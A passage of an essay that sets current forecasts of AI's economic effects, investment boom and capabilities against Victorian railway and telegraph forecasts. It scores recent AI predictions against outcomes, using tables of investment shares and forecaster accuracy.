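Many current forecasts combine four claims that the Victorian cases show to be separate: what the machine can do, how many people will use it, who will profit and how society will change. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), from the think tank ITIF, quotes Bill Gates as saying "We won’t need humans for most things in 10 years". Even if he is right about what AI will be able to do by then, employers may still want people for reasons of law, trust or cost. ITIF expects modest effects over the same decade.

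Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve, find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI use is growing rapidly but that most American firms use it lightly or not at all. They think AI has had little effect on productivity so far and that the recent improvement in productivity probably has older causes. A Stanford researcher quoted in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) is more optimistic and believes the economy has entered a "harvest phase" after years of investment.

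The economist Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, takes a position between them. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that he expects annual growth in output per hour to rise from about 1.5 percent to 2.5 percent, far below the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. He thinks perhaps a tenth of firms have learned to use AI well, while others have lost productivity because they are paying staff to experiment with it.

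Investors appear to expect much faster growth from AI. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) infers from companies' spending how much growth would justify it, and arrives at an expected long-run rate of about 7 percent a year, with substantial risk. At that rate an economy doubles in about ten years, compared with 28 years at 2.5 percent. The gap resembles the one in the 1840s between what railway investors hoped for and what the traffic could support, but nobody yet knows which of the two growth rates is wrong.

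### Is the AI boom bigger than the railways?

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, forecasts that the United States will invest $10.3 trillion in AI data centres and their power supply between 2025 and 2032. The September draft gives the AI figure in the table below, and a draft that Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March gives the others:

| Investment boom | Period | Average share of American GDP a year |
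|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecommunications | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI data centres | 2025–2032, forecast | 3.6% |

The AI figure is a forecast, while the others measure actual spending. It depends largely on projects that companies have announced but may never build, as happened with many lines of the Railway Mania. Furman puts current spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5 percent of GDP. That is close to the railways' average, but *Intelligent infrastructure*, published by the asset manager Robeco, reports that railway spending peaked at 6 percent in the 1880s.

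So far the AI boom has made little difference to the size of the American economy. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, removed the extra data centre spending from the Federal Reserve's main economic model and compared the result with what happened. The spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because roughly three-quarters of it went on imports. Including the consumer spending encouraged by higher share prices brought the total to about 0.6 percent. Like the social saving of a railway, these figures depend on a counterfactual. They also measure only the effect of building the data centres, leaving out any productivity gains from AI.

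Railway investors lost heavily in the late 1840s, and AI investors may too. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, report that three-quarters of about 200 booms that required large-scale construction ended in a bust, with a median fall in share prices of 58 percent within three years. An important difference, in their view, is that companies in many past booms built before they had paying customers. By their estimate, AI infrastructure already earns 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centres in service. To cover the cost of those planned for the next two years, revenue will have to grow by 64 percent a year, to 2.7 times its present level.

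An AI bust might also leave less behind than the railway bust did. The railways of the 1840s carried passengers long after their first shareholders had lost their money. About two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre is computing equipment, which goes out of date within years, though the buildings and power lines will last longer.

### Counting the same customer twice

AI companies can double count, as the traffic takers of the 1840s did, without being dishonest. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for a service that checks contracts. The service pays $60 of this to the company whose model it uses, and that company pays $40 to the owner of a data centre. The three suppliers report $200 of revenue between them, although the law firm spent only $100. If the data centre's owner has also invested in the model company, some of the $40 may be its own money coming back.

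Rival companies can also each forecast winning the same customers. Even the number of data centres is uncertain, because developers sometimes ask several electricity companies to supply a project they intend to build only once.

The remedy is to estimate total spending first, as Lardner did for the railways in 1846. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a data centre campus with one gigawatt of power at $41 billion and expects 183 gigawatts by 2032. The lifetimes and the rate of return below are illustrative assumptions:

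- Computing equipment costs $28 billion and lasts five years, or $5.6 billion a year.
- Buildings and power supply cost $13 billion and last 20 years, or $0.65 billion a year.
- An 8 percent return on $41 billion is about $3.3 billion a year.
- Each gigawatt must therefore earn roughly $9.5 billion a year, and 183 gigawatts about $1.7 trillion.

This is about 5 percent of current American GDP, not counting the cost of electricity or staff. If the equipment lasts only three years, the figure rises to about $2.4 trillion. Some of the money would come from customers abroad.

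Spending on travel had a fairly firm limit in Lardner's day, but the limit for AI is less clear. If AI only helps people work, companies will pay for it from what they now spend on software and services, and $1.7 trillion looks very high. If AI can replace workers, companies can also pay for it from wages, which make up roughly half of GDP. Forecasts of AI profits and of AI's economic effects therefore both depend on whether AI can replace workers, and uncertainty about that should carry over to both.

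### Who owns the scarce input

Henry George forecast the gains from California's railway by asking what everyone would need but could not easily make more of. For AI, those things are currently advanced chips, memory and electricity. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that six large AI firms committed about $300 billion to investment in 2025 and that higher chip prices are reaching buyers of consumer electronics. People who never use AI may therefore pay more for their phones.

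Shareholders have gained most visibly. According to Furman, seven companies involved in the AI buildout account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared.

These gains may not last. The supply of farmland in California was nearly fixed, but manufacturers can build more memory-chip factories, and a new design can reduce the need for a particular chip. George overlooked this kind of change when he wrote about San Francisco's harbour. Sites with large power connections are a little more like land, because a connection can take years to get. American railway companies kept only a small part of the benefits they created, so AI could also be worth far more to its users than to its investors.

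Governments can change who bears the risk. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* discusses an OpenAI executive's suggestion, which she later withdrew, that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing. It points to the land grants and loans behind the first transcontinental railroad and argues that public support should come with obligations to the public. The guaranteed returns on Indian railways are a better warning, since they gave investors little reason to object to waste.

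### Better decisions and fewer wars

Some promises about AI closely resemble those made for the Atlantic cable. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen forecast that AI advisers would help political leaders and military commanders make better decisions, with fewer mistakes and less bloodshed. Like Lord Carlisle in 1857, he assumed that deaths in war come largely from error, but good advice can also help a commander who wants to kill more people.

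Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was more careful in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He forecast that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, but saw no strong reason to think it would favour peace or democracy in the same way. He thought people would have to work for those. He avoided Gannett's mistake by treating scientific and political progress separately, although his biology forecast is far more ambitious than most Victorian forecasts that came true.

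George's forecast of a railway company's political power is a better model, and AI companies' backers are already seeking similar influence. In 2025, Andreessen's firm and other investors and executives backed a new political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

The Victorian record is much less useful for judging forecasts that people could lose control of AI. Trains and telegraphs could not pursue goals of their own, so the fact that earlier fears proved exaggerated is weak support for critics who dismiss these forecasts as another panic about a new machine.

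### How recent AI forecasts have scored

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 that included questions about AI. Participants included superforecasters, who had excellent records on earlier short-range questions, and experts in the subjects covered. By mid-2025 the institute could score four of the AI questions. Three concerned standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

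| Outcome | Superforecasters' average probability | Experts' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Result reached on a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result reached on a general knowledge test | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Result reached on a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four happened. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts. Four related questions are a small sample. The same participants were too optimistic about some climate technologies, so they were not cautious about everything.

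In another of the institute's surveys, in early 2025, most of the biosecurity experts did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems until after 2030. A model that OpenAI released that April reached this level.

The institute's newer panel of more than 300 experts answers questions about AI repeatedly, so researchers can see when and how the experts change their minds. In 2025 its median member expected AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030. This forecast gives a number and a date, and it concerns use rather than capability. It is too early to score.

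Extending a trend gave better forecasts than asking for opinions, but they were still too low. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that it had been doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would have reached a little over seven hours by November 2026. That month, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, though the comparison is rough because it used a new and harder set of tasks. A model that fails half the time may be of limited use to a business, which is one reason adoption can lag behind capability.

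AI improved even faster at mathematics. In 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao saw some of the problems in the original, easier FrontierMath test and expected them to remain too hard for AI for at least several years. When Epoch AI launched the test's hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version of Tier 4.

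Forecasts about jobs and daily work have more often been too early. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. The economist Ilian Mihov told Yicai that demand for radiologists has instead risen, since each can now handle more images. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Some teams at AI companies reached that level around then, but most other programmers did not.

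Sceptics have also been wrong about what would happen by a given date. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by 2005 the internet would prove no more important to the economy than the fax machine (quoted in Smith, 2026, *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*). He reasoned that "most people have nothing to say to each other", much as Thoreau had said of Maine and Texas.

| Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing | Beneficiaries |
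|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krugman, 1998: the internet will matter no more than the fax machine | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong by 2005 | Not stated |
| Hinton, 2016: AI will make radiologists unnecessary | Right about AI's progress, wrong about demand | Far too strong | Too early | Radiologists lose: wrong so far |
| Superforecasters, 2022: olympiad gold in about 2035 | Right | – | Ten years too late | Not stated |
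| Experts, 2022: olympiad gold in about 2030 | Right | – | Five years too late | Not stated |
| METR's trend, 2025: time horizons double every seven months | Right | About a quarter of the result | Too late | Not stated |
| Amodei, 2025: AI will write 90 percent of code | Right | Too high outside AI companies | Too early | Not stated |

### Which lessons hold

These results strongly support the lesson of Lardner's steamship forecast, that nobody should treat the present limits of a rapidly improving machine as fixed. They also support forecasting what a technology can do separately from how it will be used. Forecasters have tended to predict AI's abilities too late and its effects on work too early, just as Wood underestimated locomotives while traffic takers expected railway revenue too soon. A forecaster who knew only that most Victorian forecasts were exaggerated might have assumed the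 same of every claim about AI, and would have been badly wrong about its ability in mathematics.

The results are harder to reconcile with the idea that informed outsiders forecast as well as specialists. Maclaren, the newspaper editor, forecast train speeds better than Wood, but on AI the specialists in the 2022 tournament were less wrong than the superforecasters. Long-range forecasts also look less reliable than Morrison's success with railway profits might suggest. If AI speeds up its own development, the trend of the past five years may be a poor guide to the next five.

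The lesson about work is the least certain to apply to AI. Railways gave Britain's horses more work because trains could not take passengers and goods all the way to their destinations. Radiologists and software reviewers are now in a similar position, and will stay in it only while AI needs people to complete the work.
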